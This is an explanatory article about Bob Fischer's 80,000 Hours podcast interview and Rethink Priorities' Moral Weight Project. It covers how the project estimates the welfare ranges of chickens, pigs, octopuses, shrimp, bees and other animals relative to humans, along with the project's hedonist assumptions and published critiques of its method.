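# Bob Fischer on the 80,000 Hours Podcast: Comparing the Welfare of Humans, Chickens, Octopuses and Bees

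## The interview and the measure it explains

An interspecies welfare comparison is a judgement about how well or badly members of one species are faring compared with members of another. Governments, charities and private donors make such judgements whenever they choose between helping pigs, chickens or people, usually without writing them down. There is no accepted method for making these comparisons, and the usual tools for assessing animal welfare only compare animals of the same species.

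The Moral Weight Project was an attempt to supply a method. The philosopher Bob Fischer led it for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer dates the work from May 2021 to February 2023. The team included philosophers, neuroscientists, comparative psychologists and animal welfare scientists. In the resulting 2024 book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, Fischer describes the results as tentative and a proof of concept.

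The interview took place after the project and before the book. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers, released it on 8 March 2024 as episode 182 of its podcast. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the hosts, talks with Fischer about the project, from its basic concepts to its awkward consequences. Fischer was then a senior research manager at Rethink Priorities and an associate professor at Texas State University. He had worked on animal issues for more than a decade, though not as an orthodox defender of animal rights, and his publications include a book defending meat eating. Rodriguez tells listeners at the start that the project's results came as a shock.

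In October 2024, a reader commenting on Rethink Priorities' announcement of the book asked whom it would suit. Fischer replied that it was pitched to academics first, and that for the big picture a podcast episode was "probably the best option right now". He most likely meant the 80,000 Hours interview, released seven months earlier, though he had also discussed animal ethics on Our Hen House's *Weighing Animal Welfare w/ Bob Fischer* (2023).

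The project covers four vertebrates (chickens, pigs, salmon and carp) and seven invertebrates: octopuses, three crustaceans (crabs, crayfish and shrimp) and three insects (silkworms, bees and black soldier flies). The team picked them mainly because people farm them in large numbers. Fischer says cows are missing because farmers raise very few cattle by comparison. Hardly anyone farms octopuses yet, but the team included them because it was worried about companies' plans to start.

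### A choice without a common unit

Fischer's recurring example is a funder choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, and a campaign that presses companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Even comparing bed nets with clean drinking water is hard, but health economists have a unit for it, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is one year of healthy human life lost to early death, illness or disability. On this measure, a programme that averts more DALYs per dollar does more good per dollar.

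Nothing similar exists for the hens. In his 2025 article *Beyond ordinal scales*, Fischer points out that standard welfare assessments only rank conditions. They rate a cage as worse than a barn but don't measure how much worse. That is enough for a farmer choosing between housing systems, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether moving a thousand hens into the barn outweighs a year of a child's life.

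Fischer says in the 80,000 Hours interview that some funders had avoided comparing the value of helping people and helping animals by giving part of their budget to each, a strategy called worldview diversification. He thinks this is quite reasonable given how hard the comparison is. However, the strategy gives a funder no way to tell whether a 90/10 split is better than a 60/40 one.

Others weighted animals' welfare by neuron count. If a chicken has some fraction of a human's neurons, its welfare gets that fraction of the weight. Fischer does not think this is crazy. He compares it to how economists use income as a proxy for human wellbeing, which everyone knows is crude but they still do because the data exist. However, neuron counts vary with body size, among other problems, and Adam Shriver, a colleague at Rethink Priorities, wrote a report against relying on them.

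The remaining approach was to consult one's feelings, which Fischer describes as "look into our hearts" and plug in whatever number turns up. Rodriguez finds this alarming because she thought about chickens quite differently before and after meeting one. Fischer replies that most people can remember feeling almost nothing for some group of human beings, then coming to care about them after some contact. Feelings that change so much on so little evidence are an unreliable basis for the number. A survey of feelings can also reveal only the rate at which people *are* indifferent between helping hens and saving a year of human life, whereas the funder wanted the rate at which they *ought* to be.

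### Buckets of water

Fischer uses "moral weight" to mean a factor that converts an amount of one species' welfare into a human unit. To find one, the team had to say what welfare is, and it made two assumptions, hedonism and unitarianism. Hedonism is the theory that a life goes well or badly for the one who lives it only through valenced states, which are experiences that feel good (positive valence) or bad (negative valence). Sentience is the capacity to have such experiences. Unitarianism is the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Under these two assumptions, a human's pain can count for more than a hen's only if there is more of it.

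Fischer illustrates this with buckets of water. The water is welfare, the buckets are individuals, and a bucket's size, which can be large or tiny, is the individual's capacity for welfare. Under unitarianism, a litre counts the same in any bucket, so a large bucket has no special status and just holds more.

Rodriguez suggests that the buckets differ in size because a human can suffer from things a toad cannot, such as a friend moving away. Fischer adds that some animals may have only a coarse sense of how well or badly things are going for them. He also mentions a less innocent motive for believing in a difference, which is that it would help to justify treating animals in ways people would never accept for humans. Tatjana Višak argued in a 2022 book that capacity for welfare does not differ in this way across species. In *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, a review of that book, Faria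 (2024) treats whether capacities are equal or vary as a question to settle before any systematic comparison can start.

Rodriguez's toad example also shows how easily people forget the hedonist assumption. A human life contains more kinds of misery than a toad's, but under hedonism variety adds nothing by itself. Disappointment over a lost football match matters exactly as much as it hurts. Fischer thinks people often mistake the range of things they can feel for how intensely they can feel them.

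A bucket's size represents an individual's capacity for welfare, which is what the team calls its welfare range multiplied by its lifespan. The welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare the individual can have at one time. The project estimates only the range, as a fraction of the human range, because charities rarely need to compare whole lives. They weigh years of benefit to chickens against years of benefit to people, so they need a momentary measure that they can multiply by the number of years the benefit lasts.

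For humans, Rethink Priorities defines "best", the top of the welfare range, as the average welfare of an average person in full health, and for each animal it uses the analogous state. It doesn't use the most ecstatic moment a creature can experience because, as Fischer concedes, nobody has the tools to compare a person on MDMA with a chicken really enjoying some corn. For simplicity, it assumes that the bottom of the range is as far below neutral as the top is above it.

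Practicality is one reason for setting the top of the human range at full health. The stronger reason is that a DALY is a year of life in full health, so a year at the top of the range is worth one DALY by definition. If the top were ecstasy, converting to DALYs would first require working out what share of ecstasy an ordinary healthy year amounts to.

Rethink Priorities also describes its figures as estimates of "relative peak intensities", and the evidence it collected concerns how intense an animal's experiences can get. The ratio between a chicken's peak and a human's equals the ratio between their typical good states only if a healthy chicken is about as far below its own peak as a healthy human is. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the definition alone.

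### From a hen to a DALY

Rethink Priorities works through an example with invented numbers. It assumes that a chicken's welfare range is 10% of a human's. It also assumes that, averaged over a year, a hen in a conventional cage is 50% of the way from neutral to the bottom of her range, and a hen in a cage-free system is 25% of the way.

If the human range runs from −50 to 50, the chicken's range, which is a tenth as wide, runs from −5 to 5. The caged hen is at −2.5 and the cage-free hen at −1.25, so the reform is worth 1.25 points. A year of healthy human life is worth 50 points on the same scale, so the reform averts the equivalent of 1.25/50 = 0.025 DALYs per hen per year.

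The steps stay the same if the range is one third, close to the project's published median for chickens of 0.332:

| | Range one tenth of a human's | Range one third of a human's |
|---|---|---|
| Hen's scale, with humans at −50 to 50 | −5 to 5 | −16.7 to 16.7 |
| Hen in a conventional cage | −2.5 | −8.3 |
| Hen in a cage-free system | −1.25 | −4.2 |
| Gain per hen | 1.25 | 4.2 |
| DALYs averted per hen per year | 0.025 | 0.083 |
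| Hens to house cage-free for a year to avert one DALY | 40 | 12 |

In general, the DALYs averted equal the welfare range multiplied by the share of the negative half that the reform recovers, the number of hens, and the number of years. A funder who doubts that cages are as bad as 50%, and so halves the improvement, changes the answer as much as one who halves the welfare range. The Moral Weight Project supplies only the welfare range, so funders need another source for how badly off a caged hen is relative to how badly off a hen can be.

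In the 80,000 Hours interview, Fischer gives a quicker version of the calculation, in which a cage-free system makes hens "40% better off" and a hen's welfare range is one tenth of a human's. Multiplying these gives a gain of 4% of a human unit per hen. That is right if "40% better off" means that the reform recovers 40% of the negative half of the hen's range. If it means that the reform removes 40% of the suffering of a hen who starts halfway down the negative range, the gain is 2%.

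### What "a third" means

Fischer gives the chicken figure as roughly a third and immediately cautions that "we're not saying one human equals three chickens". The figure compares how intense the pleasures and pains of chickens and humans can be at a given moment. It does not rank individuals or measure the value of their lives.

Rodriguez then tries a more careful paraphrase, that averting an hour of suffering for three chickens is about as important as averting an hour of suffering for one person. Fischer doesn't dispute this, but admits he isn't totally comfortable with it either. His denial is therefore narrower than it sounds. Given hedonism and unitarianism, three to one is the exchange rate for an hour of suffering, as long as each sufferer is equally far down their own scale. If a hen and a person were in equally intense pain, unitarianism would count them one for one. The ratio arises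 because a hen halfway down her range is, on this estimate, in about a third as much pain as a person halfway down theirs.

Fischer suspects that most people would have balked almost as much if the project had equated 300 hours of chicken suffering with one hour of human suffering. Some of the discomfort comes from accepting any exchange rate at all, and the aim of doing the most good commits people to one before anyone has estimated anything about chickens.

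An animal's capacity for welfare over its whole life also depends on how long it lives. Rethink Priorities gives the example of an animal with a welfare range of 0.5, meaning its experiences can be half as intense as a human's, that lives for 10 years, compared with a human who lives for 80. The animal's capacity for welfare is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the human's is 1 × 80 = 80, so the animal has one sixteenth, or 6.25%, of the human's capacity. With a welfare range of one third and the same lifespan, it would have one twenty-fourth.

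That larger gap seldom enters a funder's calculations directly. Total capacity would matter to someone choosing between creating an animal life and creating a human one, but few donors face that choice. They compare healthy years for people with a reform, or with farmers breeding fewer animals, and the DALY count already includes the length of human life. Saving a child who would otherwise have lost 60 healthy years averts 60 DALYs. On the invented cage figures, matching that would mean keeping 2,400 hens out of conventional cages for a year if a hen's welfare range is one tenth of a human's, or 720 hens if it is one third.

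Rodriguez imagines a trolley heading for chickens on one track, with a person on the other, and cannot imagine ever being comfortable sending it towards the person. Fischer replies that there is perhaps almost no number of strangers he would sacrifice his children to save, yet he does not believe his children matter more than other people in any objective sense. If so, reluctance to send the trolley towards the person is weak evidence about how much a chicken can feel.

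Someone can also accept the estimate of intensity but decline to use it as a moral weight. In October 2024 Fischer told a critic of the project that the figures are moral weights only under the project's assumptions, and that people who reject those assumptions "definitely shouldn't use our numbers as moral weights". He thinks people who believe pleasure and pain are only one part of welfare should take the numbers as a baseline and adjust them.

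## How the estimates were made and what they say

Nobody can directly measure how intense an animal's pain is. Even with people, researchers rely on behaviour, bodily changes and what the person tells them, and animals can't describe their pain. So the team looked for proxies, which are observable traits that might come with stronger or weaker pleasures and pains.

### From theories of pain to a list of traits

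To choose the proxies, the team asked what valenced states, such as pleasure and pain, are for. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* starts from three theories. These states may represent information that matters for survival, such as "that's good" or "that's really bad". They may be a common currency for decisions, which lets an animal weigh food against danger. They may also help an animal learn which actions turn out well. More than one of these theories can be true.

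Each theory suggests abilities to look for. If pain represents information, an animal that can represent more might have a wider range of pain, so numerical ability is on the list. Fischer admits in the 80,000 Hours interview that it doesn't seem to have much to do with welfare in itself. Reversal learning, in which an animal stops doing what used to earn a reward and switches to something else, is relevant to the learning theory. Other proxies are more familiar, such as whether an animal uses painkillers when it can get them, cares for its young or shows signs of anxiety.

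An animal's abilities are weak evidence of how intensely it can feel. An animal that can count may represent its injuries in more detail without feeling more pain. Rethink Priorities shares some of the doubts about particular proxies, but says that each proxy has support from at least one version of hedonism or theory of valence. The team had no independent way to check the final estimates, so it had no good basis for removing proxies.

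The reviewers, who also included entomologists, fish welfare researchers and a veterinarian, then searched the literature for over 90 traits in each of the 11 species. If nobody had studied a trait in the species itself, they looked at its family and then its order. They aimed to spend an hour on each pairing of species and trait, and often spent two or three. They graded each trait "likely yes", "lean yes", "lean no" or "likely no", or "unknown" if they found no study that addressed it fairly directly.

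Different fields had different standards of proof. At first, honey bees got a "lean yes" for transitive inference (working out that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C), while pigs got a "lean no". Pig researchers had demanded stronger evidence, so the team moved pigs to "lean yes". New reviewers also rechecked 15% of the traits for each species. They never changed a yes to a no or the reverse, but they changed a few unknowns to "lean yes".

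The finished table has many unknowns and very few "no" entries, partly because scientists find it easier to publish a paper showing that an animal has an ability than one showing that it lacks it. Rethink Priorities concedes that this may make its estimates too high. It would accept a discount of 25% to 50%, which would lower the median for chickens from 0.332 to between 0.17 and 0.25, but not a discount of 90%.

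### From traits to ranges

No theory specifies how much intensity a trait adds, so the team built several models based on different guesses. One counts 37 traits related to pleasure and pain and weights them equally. Another uses a cubic formula, so the range grows faster as the traits add up. A third uses only neuron counts. An "undiluted experiences" model gives simpler animals *larger* ranges because it assumes that an animal that can't reason about its distress feels it at full strength.

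The team built an "equality model", which gives every species the same range, but left it out because critics could have accused the team of biasing the results in favour of animals. It left out other models because too much data was missing or they needed extra assumptions. Vasco Grilo (2025) writes in *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the January 2023 estimates combined nine models, each with a weight of one ninth.

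The estimates depend heavily on the choice of model. Grilo reports that if shrimp are sentient, their welfare range is 0.296 under the model with 37 equal traits and 0.0147 under the cubic model, a twentyfold difference.

The team combined the models with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the resulting welfare range, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is, at least if the truth lies somewhere among the models.

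The next step was to adjust for the possibility that some animals have more experience per second than others. The evidence for this is flicker fusion, the speed at which a flashing light starts to look steady. Fischer gives the example of a spinning fan, where some animals can still see separate blades at speeds where humans see only a blur. If their eyes take in more moments per second, they may also have more experience per second.

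Jason Schukraft, who had studied the question for Rethink Priorities, estimated about a 70% chance that species differ in their rate of experience in a morally relevant way, and about a 40% chance that flicker fusion roughly tracks this rate under ideal conditions. The team scaled down the adjustment accordingly. Fischer says the adjustment mostly affects the extremes of the estimates, and mentions that the philosopher Andreas Mogensen is very sceptical of reading the evidence this way.

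Last, the team adjusted each range for the probability that the species is sentient at all.

### Two sets of figures

The figures in the interview are the medians from January 2023. The means in the table come from Laura Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the technical report behind those estimates. The last column gives the means from the 2024 book, as Grilo reports them.

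| Species | 2023 median | 2023 5th to 95th percentile | 2023 mean | Book mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 | 0.484 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.326 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 | 0.349 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 | 0.175 | 0.24 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 | 0.148 | – |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 | 0.136 | – |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 | 0.119 | – |
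| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 | 0.190 | 0.08 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 | 0.093 | – |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 | 0.018 | – |

Fischer and Rodriguez talk about these numbers as intensities. Fischer says, for example, that a pig's pains can be about half as intense as a human's. However, the numbers already account for the chance that the animal feels nothing. This makes little difference for an animal that is almost certainly sentient, but a large difference for one whose sentience is less certain. Rethink Priorities put the probability that crayfish are sentient at about 45%, so their median of 0.038 corresponds to a range of very roughly 0.08 if they do feel pain. Multiplying the published figure by a probability of sentience would therefore count the same uncertainty twice.

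The very low 5th percentiles come largely from the neuron-count model. A pig has 0.5% as many neurons as a human, which matches the 0.005 at the bottom of its interval. Because the model has 11% of the total weight, it can determine the 5th percentile almost on its own. Without it, the bottom of the pig's interval would be 0.20. The interval therefore mostly reflects disagreement between the models.

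In 2025 Fischer told Grilo that the team now stands behind only what it published in the book. Grilo then listed the book's means for six species, giving shrimp 0.27, the same as octopuses. The shrimp figure looks like a slip, because Grilo gives the book's figure as 0.08 in a comment on Nick Laing's *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?* (2025).

The lower shrimp figure also fits Grilo's analysis of the book. Grilo found that each species' neuron count as a fraction of a human's, raised to the power 0.188, explained 78.6% of the variance in the book's ranges. Fitting such a curve to the six species gives exactly these two numbers if the shrimp figure is 0.08, but an exponent of 0.155 if it is 0.27. Because these six species are enough to reproduce Grilo's numbers, the match also suggests that the book's table has no figures for bees or salmon.

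Grilo compares the book's means with the medians from 2023, which makes the estimates look 2.7 times higher for carp and 5.6 times higher for black soldier flies. But the 2023 estimates for these species have long upper tails, which pull their means far above their medians. If means are compared with means, the estimates rise by about 40% for carp and about two thirds for black soldier flies, and fall by almost a quarter for octopuses and more than half for shrimp.

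A change of models probably explains much of this. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) describes what is apparently the book's method, which uses only three models. One is the equality model, which the team left out in 2023. The second combines neuron counts with neuron density, and the third adds up 48 behavioural traits. Brobin mentions neither the undiluted experiences model nor the flicker-fusion adjustment, the two features that allowed some animals to score above humans. Removing them would lower the means for shrimp and octopuses, and including the equality model would raise those for carp and flies. Higher probabilities of sentience may also have contributed.

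Fischer would rather people didn't focus on the exact numbers in either set. He prefers three broader claims, which all assume hedonism and that the animals are sentient:

- None of the four vertebrates has a welfare range more than double that of another (credence 0.7).
- The ranges of humans and these vertebrates are within a factor of ten of one another (credence 0.65).
- The invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of 100 of the vertebrates' (credence 0.6).

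Fischer acknowledges in the interview that the last two claims together allow an invertebrate's welfare range to be a thousandth of a human's. Both claims are far from certain. The team estimates a 35% chance that even the one about humans and vertebrates is wrong.

The broader claims rest on the team's judgement as well as its models. They don't follow directly from the table, in which pigs score nine times as high as salmon and both fish score below a tenth of a human. Part of the gap comes from the adjustment for sentience, and the team suspects that most of the rest comes from a lack of research on fish.

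### Bees, salmon and octopuses

Bees score higher than salmon, which Rethink Priorities finds implausible. Fischer says the ranking just reflects ignorance. A group of researchers charmed by bees has studied their abilities, but few people have studied the mental lives of the fish they eat. The method counts missing evidence against an animal, so a little-studied species scores low regardless of its abilities.

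The last step may also have lowered the estimate for salmon. A reader of the January 2023 estimates pointed out that the team had used its starting probability of sentience for crabs, which averaged 43%, for salmon and carp as well. The final probabilities stayed close to the starting ones.

The team kept the result for bees and salmon because they didn't know how to correct it without being arbitrary, and because they worried about their own bias towards vertebrates. The intervals for the two animals also overlap so much that the team wasn't claiming a real difference.

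Rethink Priorities calculated an even odder ranking but left it out of its main estimates. In the model that counts 37 traits equally, nematodes score 0.389, well above shrimp. One nematode, *C. elegans*, has only 302 neurons but is among the most studied animals. Fischer says the team never intended its models for such animals, but the ranking shows how much the amount of research on an animal can affect its score.

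The top of the octopus interval is 1.471, well above a human's range, and the intervals for shrimp and pigs also go above 1. One reason is the flicker-fusion adjustment. The other is the possibility, which Fischer attributes to Richard Dawkins, that simpler animals may need stronger pain to keep them away from danger because they learn and remember less. Fischer doesn't endorse either hypothesis, but he didn't think the team could rule them out.

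The octopus estimate would be much higher if each animal had nine minds, one for each arm and one for the central brain. Octopuses have many neurons in their arms, and the arms sometimes seem to explore on their own while the animal attends to something else. If each of the nine minds had the median range of 0.213, one octopus would have a combined range of 1.9, almost twice a human's.

Similar questions arise about birds, which lack the structure that joins the two halves of a human brain. When surgeons cut this structure in people, one half sometimes seems to lack information that the other has. Rodriguez raises multitasking as an alternative explanation for octopuses. She can cook with her hands while holding a conversation, and nobody thinks her hands have minds of their own.

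The team wrote a report on the question and decided against the idea that an octopus has nine minds. The team assumes by default that an animal evolved as one coordinated system, and it's hard to see what evolutionary purpose several separate minds would serve. Arms that seem to act independently aren't strong enough evidence to overturn that assumption, because a more modest explanation, such as arms that are very good at sensing, would account for the behaviour just as well.

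### How far to trust the method

Brobin's strongest objection is to treating traits as either present or absent. Shrimp and bonobos both count as social, although bonobos almost certainly have far more complex social lives. Rethink Priorities accepts the criticism and says the estimates could change significantly if reversal learning turned out to have ten levels and shrimp reached only the second.

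However, the studies rarely allow that kind of grading. Reversal learning might be possible to grade, since researchers can count how many trials an animal needs. But nobody knows how to express a hen's care for her chicks as a fraction of a human parent's, and Fischer fears that any attempt would introduce a bias towards humans. He suggests surveying experts if funding is available.

The scoring also makes very small ranges almost impossible. "Likely no" means a probability between 0% and 25%, so Grilo treats it as 12.5%. In the model with 37 equal traits, a single "likely no" therefore gives an animal 0.125/37, or about 0.003, of a human's range before any adjustment for sentience. The model could never produce a range for shrimp as small as a millionth of a human's, whatever the evidence about shrimp. Brobin suspects that a list of 5,000 traits instead of 48 would also widen the gap, because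 cognitively sophisticated animals probably have a much larger number of narrow abilities.

Neuron counts give a figure of roughly a millionth, since a shrimp has about 80,000 neurons and a human 86 billion. But Brobin thinks Adam Shriver made a strong case against using these counts. Many neurons may serve only cognitive tasks such as arithmetic, in which case adding more of them wouldn't make pain worse. Neurons also differ in size, firing rate and number of connections, so two animals with the same count could have very different welfare ranges. Fischer adds that brains can perform the same function with very different numbers of neurons.

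The effect of neuron counts on the results depends on how one combines them with the other evidence. Responding to Laing's *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* (2024), Fischer said that giving neuron counts considerably more weight would make little difference, and that even a 20% credence in animals having no welfare range wouldn't cut the estimates tenfold. This is true of an ordinary average, where putting 20% of the weight on zero lowers the result by 20%.

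Grilo prefers a geometric mean, which multiplies the neuron fraction by Rethink Priorities' estimate and takes the square root. This gives 0.029 for chickens, less than a tenth of their 2023 median, and 0.00017 for shrimp, less than a hundredth of theirs. The choice of average can therefore affect the estimates as much as research on animal behaviour does.

The book's estimates can be predicted fairly well from neuron counts using Grilo's exponent of 0.188, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the book's method just counts neurons. The relationship is very flat, so an animal with a thousandth of a human's neurons would have about 27% of a human's welfare range. Brobin suggests that animals may need more neurons to have more of the abilities on the list. One of the three models also uses neuron data directly, and with only six species, many other traits that vary with body size might fit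 just as well.

Brobin concludes that people should have very low confidence in the results. Fischer replied the next day that he agreed with all of the limitations, but that correcting them would raise some estimates and lower others. Better research on neglected species would raise the figures for fish and flies, while grading traits by degree would lower some figures, and nobody knows what the net effect would be.

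He also called the models "toy models" that no one should trust on their own. He said they make sense only alongside a broader argument for presuming that differences between species are small. He thinks people should have low confidence in the alternatives too.

Laing wants a new team to start almost from scratch, without anyone who worked on the original project and with some members who are more sceptical about animals. Fischer welcomes other approaches, including ones unfriendly to animals, but would much prefer a consortium to separate teams because the task is so large. He says Rethink Priorities has plenty of ideas for improving its own method and lacks only the funding to pursue them.

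## The assumptions that keep the differences small

Fischer's broader argument for small differences doesn't need a table of traits. It has three premises:

1. Under hedonism, only the intensity of pleasures and pains matters, not their variety.
2. Nobody has found a feature of human brains that would make human pain many times more intense than a chicken's.
3. Nobody should assume a difference that they can't justify.

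Fischer concludes that the welfare ranges of humans and other animals are probably close. In the interview, he says he expected larger gaps and could have reworked the method to produce them, but the version that seemed most natural didn't.

### Variety and intensity

The first premise follows from hedonism, but it does less to keep the differences small if variety itself affects intensity. In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer grants that humans probably have feelings that chickens lack, such as those that come with romantic love. But he argues that the pain of losing a friend isn't necessarily worse, at any given moment, than the pain of breaking a limb. Excruciating pain also overwhelms other mental abilities, so people may be most like other animals when they are in agony.

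In *Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species*, an earlier report for Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft thinks a wider variety of emotions probably does widen the range of intensity. Fear of death may be among the worst things anyone can feel, and negative emotions make physical pain feel worse. An animal with fewer emotions might therefore have a lower peak intensity, which could make the differences between species larger.

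Some physical pains may be so strong that they block out emotion, in which case the worst suffering could be equally intense across species, but everyday experience could still differ. Schukraft imagines pigs and chickens that can both reach −100 and +100, although pigs commonly range from −90 to +90 and chickens only from −10 to +10. This everyday range matters for Rethink Priorities' conversions into DALYs because it sets the top of its human range at an ordinary healthy life. Fischer's point about agony doesn't establish how wide the everyday range is for each species.

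### What could make human pain worse

Most people would probably say that intelligence is what makes human brains special. Schukraft considered several mental abilities and found that most could make suffering either worse or milder. Someone who can think about the future may dread the next migraine, but can also take comfort in knowing that an injection will soon be over. The ability to direct one's attention probably makes pain milder, since people who are better at ignoring distractions are less sensitive to pain in experiments.

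Intelligence might also divide the range more finely without widening it. Fischer borrows Henry Shevlin's names for the two possibilities. The "expansion hypothesis" is that more sophisticated animals have more extreme experiences, and the "compression hypothesis" is that they only make finer distinctions. In that case, one animal might distinguish 99 grades of pain below its worst and another only three, even though the worst is equally bad for both.

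Fischer's evolutionary argument supports the view that species differ little in how intense their pain can be. If new mental abilities had made stronger pains useful, the strongest human pains should be connected to using those abilities. Instead they come from injury, hunger and thirst, as in other animals. People don't feel agony when they neglect a duty that would secure their food next year. This is decent evidence against the idea that humans evolved stronger pains because these helped them use their intelligence. Stronger pains could still have evolved as a side effect, but Fischer sets this possibility aside because he sees no obvious reason to believe it.

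Another candidate comes from Barbara Finlay and Supriya Syal. Schukraft cites their argument that humans came to find some situations painful that other primates don't, because visible distress brings help. That would mean humans feel pain in more situations, though not necessarily worse pain.

Schukraft also doubts that any animal has only extremely faint feelings, because a barely noticeable pain would do little to make it flee. Someone could reply that only relative strength matters, so an insect could rank its options using feelings that are all faint. Schukraft answers that how much a pain hurts would then no longer determine how badly an animal wants to escape it, and that anyone who holds this view needs to give an evolutionary explanation for it. The argument sets only a vague minimum, since a pain a hundredth as strong as the worst human pain might still be quite noticeable.

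Schukraft calls the idea that animals that learn poorly need stronger pain signals "entirely speculative". Learning may depend on how regularly pain follows an action rather than on how strong the pain is. Short-lived animals also have less time to benefit from what they learn. Alonso and Schuck-Paim add that evolution has to trade the benefits of intense feelings against their drawbacks, including the energy they use. An animal might need intense pain but not evolve it because the drawbacks are too great. There is still some chance that simpler animals have ranges above the human one, but the idea that they need stronger signals is no reason to expect it.

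The case for similarity is strongest for mammals. Their emotional systems resemble ours in anatomy and behaviour, and Schukraft thinks this better supports their having a range roughly similar to ours than humans having a much wider one. The evidence is much thinner for birds, fish and invertebrates. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Fischer points out that researchers use fruit flies as models of human pain and depression, and celebrate how similar the flies' neurology is to ours. But a fly can be a useful model of depression without feeling anything as strongly as a person does.

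### Equality as a starting point

The third premise puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a difference. In his reply to Brobin, Fischer says the project's approach is to minimise differences the team can't justify.

However, a lack of evidence for a difference isn't evidence of equality. Schukraft thought it would be surprising if the range were uniform across species, given how much their nervous systems and social lives vary. Even people differ in how much the same injury hurts. Equality can still be a sensible middle guess if the unknown differences could go either way, but that doesn't make it likely that the true figure is close to it.

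Tatjana Višak defends equality as a philosophical position rather than assuming it from the start. In Višak's view, as Faria explains, a happy mouse can in principle be as well off as a happy human. Pleasure and pain evolved to help individuals choose among their options, and they do this for mice just as they do for people. Višak also argues that equality fits several theories of welfare besides hedonism. For example, if doing well means fulfilling one's own nature, a mouse can do so as completely as a human.

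By this standard, Rethink Priorities' figure of a third for chickens is too low. But pain can serve the same purpose in two animals and still differ in intensity. Faria thinks Višak's case would be stronger with more discussion of intensity in the book.

### Why hedonism?

Fischer begins his case for hedonism by repeatedly asking, as a child might, why someone wants a job, a friendship or a political victory. He thinks the answers often end with somebody feeling better, and that nobody needs a further reason to prevent pain.

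Fischer has doubts about hedonism, though. To him, some things seem worth knowing even if they make life worse and nobody can act on them. He also mentions the experience machine, an imaginary device that simulates any life its user wants. The user only seems to achieve things, and many people wouldn't plug in. Fischer says hedonism seems right when people think of themselves as animals, but less so when they think of themselves as agents who value knowledge and achievement.

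He can partly explain these doubts away. People who chase pleasure directly tend to end up with less of it, so even a hedonist has reason to value other things. But he finds it hard to see how all good feelings could fit on one scale. This is a problem for the project as well as for hedonism, because a welfare range needs such a scale.

Readers of Rethink Priorities' estimates also argued about the experience machine. Joel Tan, who researches which human causes to prioritise, pointed out that people don't want friends who secretly hate them, even if they would never find out. Vasco Grilo replied that a hedonist who cares about everyone can prefer the real world, because real friends have feelings and simulated ones don't. Michael St. Jules then imagined that everyone had their own machine, which removes Grilo's reason for preferring reality. St. Jules thought most people would still choose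 real contact, even if it made them somewhat worse off. Grilo replied that people are reacting to words such as "genuine" and "isolated", and that their preference is very weak evidence.

### Tortured Tim

Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* tries to work out how much rejecting hedonism changes welfare range estimates, using a thought experiment. Tortured Tim has friends, love, knowledge and every other good except pleasure, but he is in the worst pain a person can feel. Fischer thinks Tim is badly off at that moment. If he weren't, it would make sense for him, for his own sake, to choose an extra day of torture over dying a day sooner.

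Suppose that pleasure and pain can move welfare between −H and +H, and that all other goods together add at most N. Tim's welfare is then −H + N. If he is badly off, this is below zero, so N is smaller than H. The top of the full human range, H + N, is therefore below 2H. If other bads, such as betrayal, together subtract less than H, the bottom is above −2H. The full range is then less than 4H wide, so including the goods and bads that hedonism leaves out less than doubles the 2H range for pleasure and pain alone.

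Rethink Priorities reaches a higher limit because torture may also destroy some of Tim's other goods. He can keep his friends but can hardly exercise his autonomy. If he has lost half of these goods, judging him badly off only shows that N/2 is less than H, so N could be almost 2H. With bads of the same size, the full range could be almost 6H, or three times the hedonic one. This is why the project says that rejecting hedonism might cut its animal estimates by about two thirds. To be cautious, Rethink Priorities then allows for a factor of ten.

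The table shows what each limit does to the 2023 median for chickens if they have none of the other goods or bads:

| What the human range includes besides pleasure and pain | Most it can grow | Lowest figure for chickens |
|---|---|---|
| Other goods, all of which Tim keeps | 1.5 times | 0.22 |
| Other goods and bads, each smaller than H | 2 times | 0.17 |
| Other goods and bads, with half the goods lost under torture | 3 times | 0.11 |
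| Rethink Priorities' cautious allowance | 10 times | 0.03 |

The thought experiment has a weakness that makes the last row important. Tim is in the worst possible pain, but the project's range for human welfare only runs from an ordinary healthy life to an equal distance below neutral. Suppose the worst agony is ten times as far below neutral as the pleasures of ordinary health are above it. Then Tim's case only shows that the other goods add less than ten times as much as those pleasures. A healthy human year, and so a DALY, could be worth up to eleven times its hedonic value.

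Some people also reject the judgement about Tim. When Fischer presented the case at a university, one listener said it was obvious that Tim had one of the *better* lives. Fischer responded with an incredulous stare, which he says he now feels guilty about. Rodriguez wonders whether some people being tortured would still want to live because they value life so deeply. Fischer accepts that this isn't crazy. He says the project remains informative as long as people don't think non-hedonic goods are roughly 100 times more important than pleasure and pain.

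Tan objects that Rethink Priorities' estimates aren't robust to different theories of welfare. If life itself has great value that most animals can't share in, a healthy human year could be worth far more than an animal's. Tim is alive too, so judging him badly off puts a limit on the value of life itself, but Tan doesn't have to accept that judgement.

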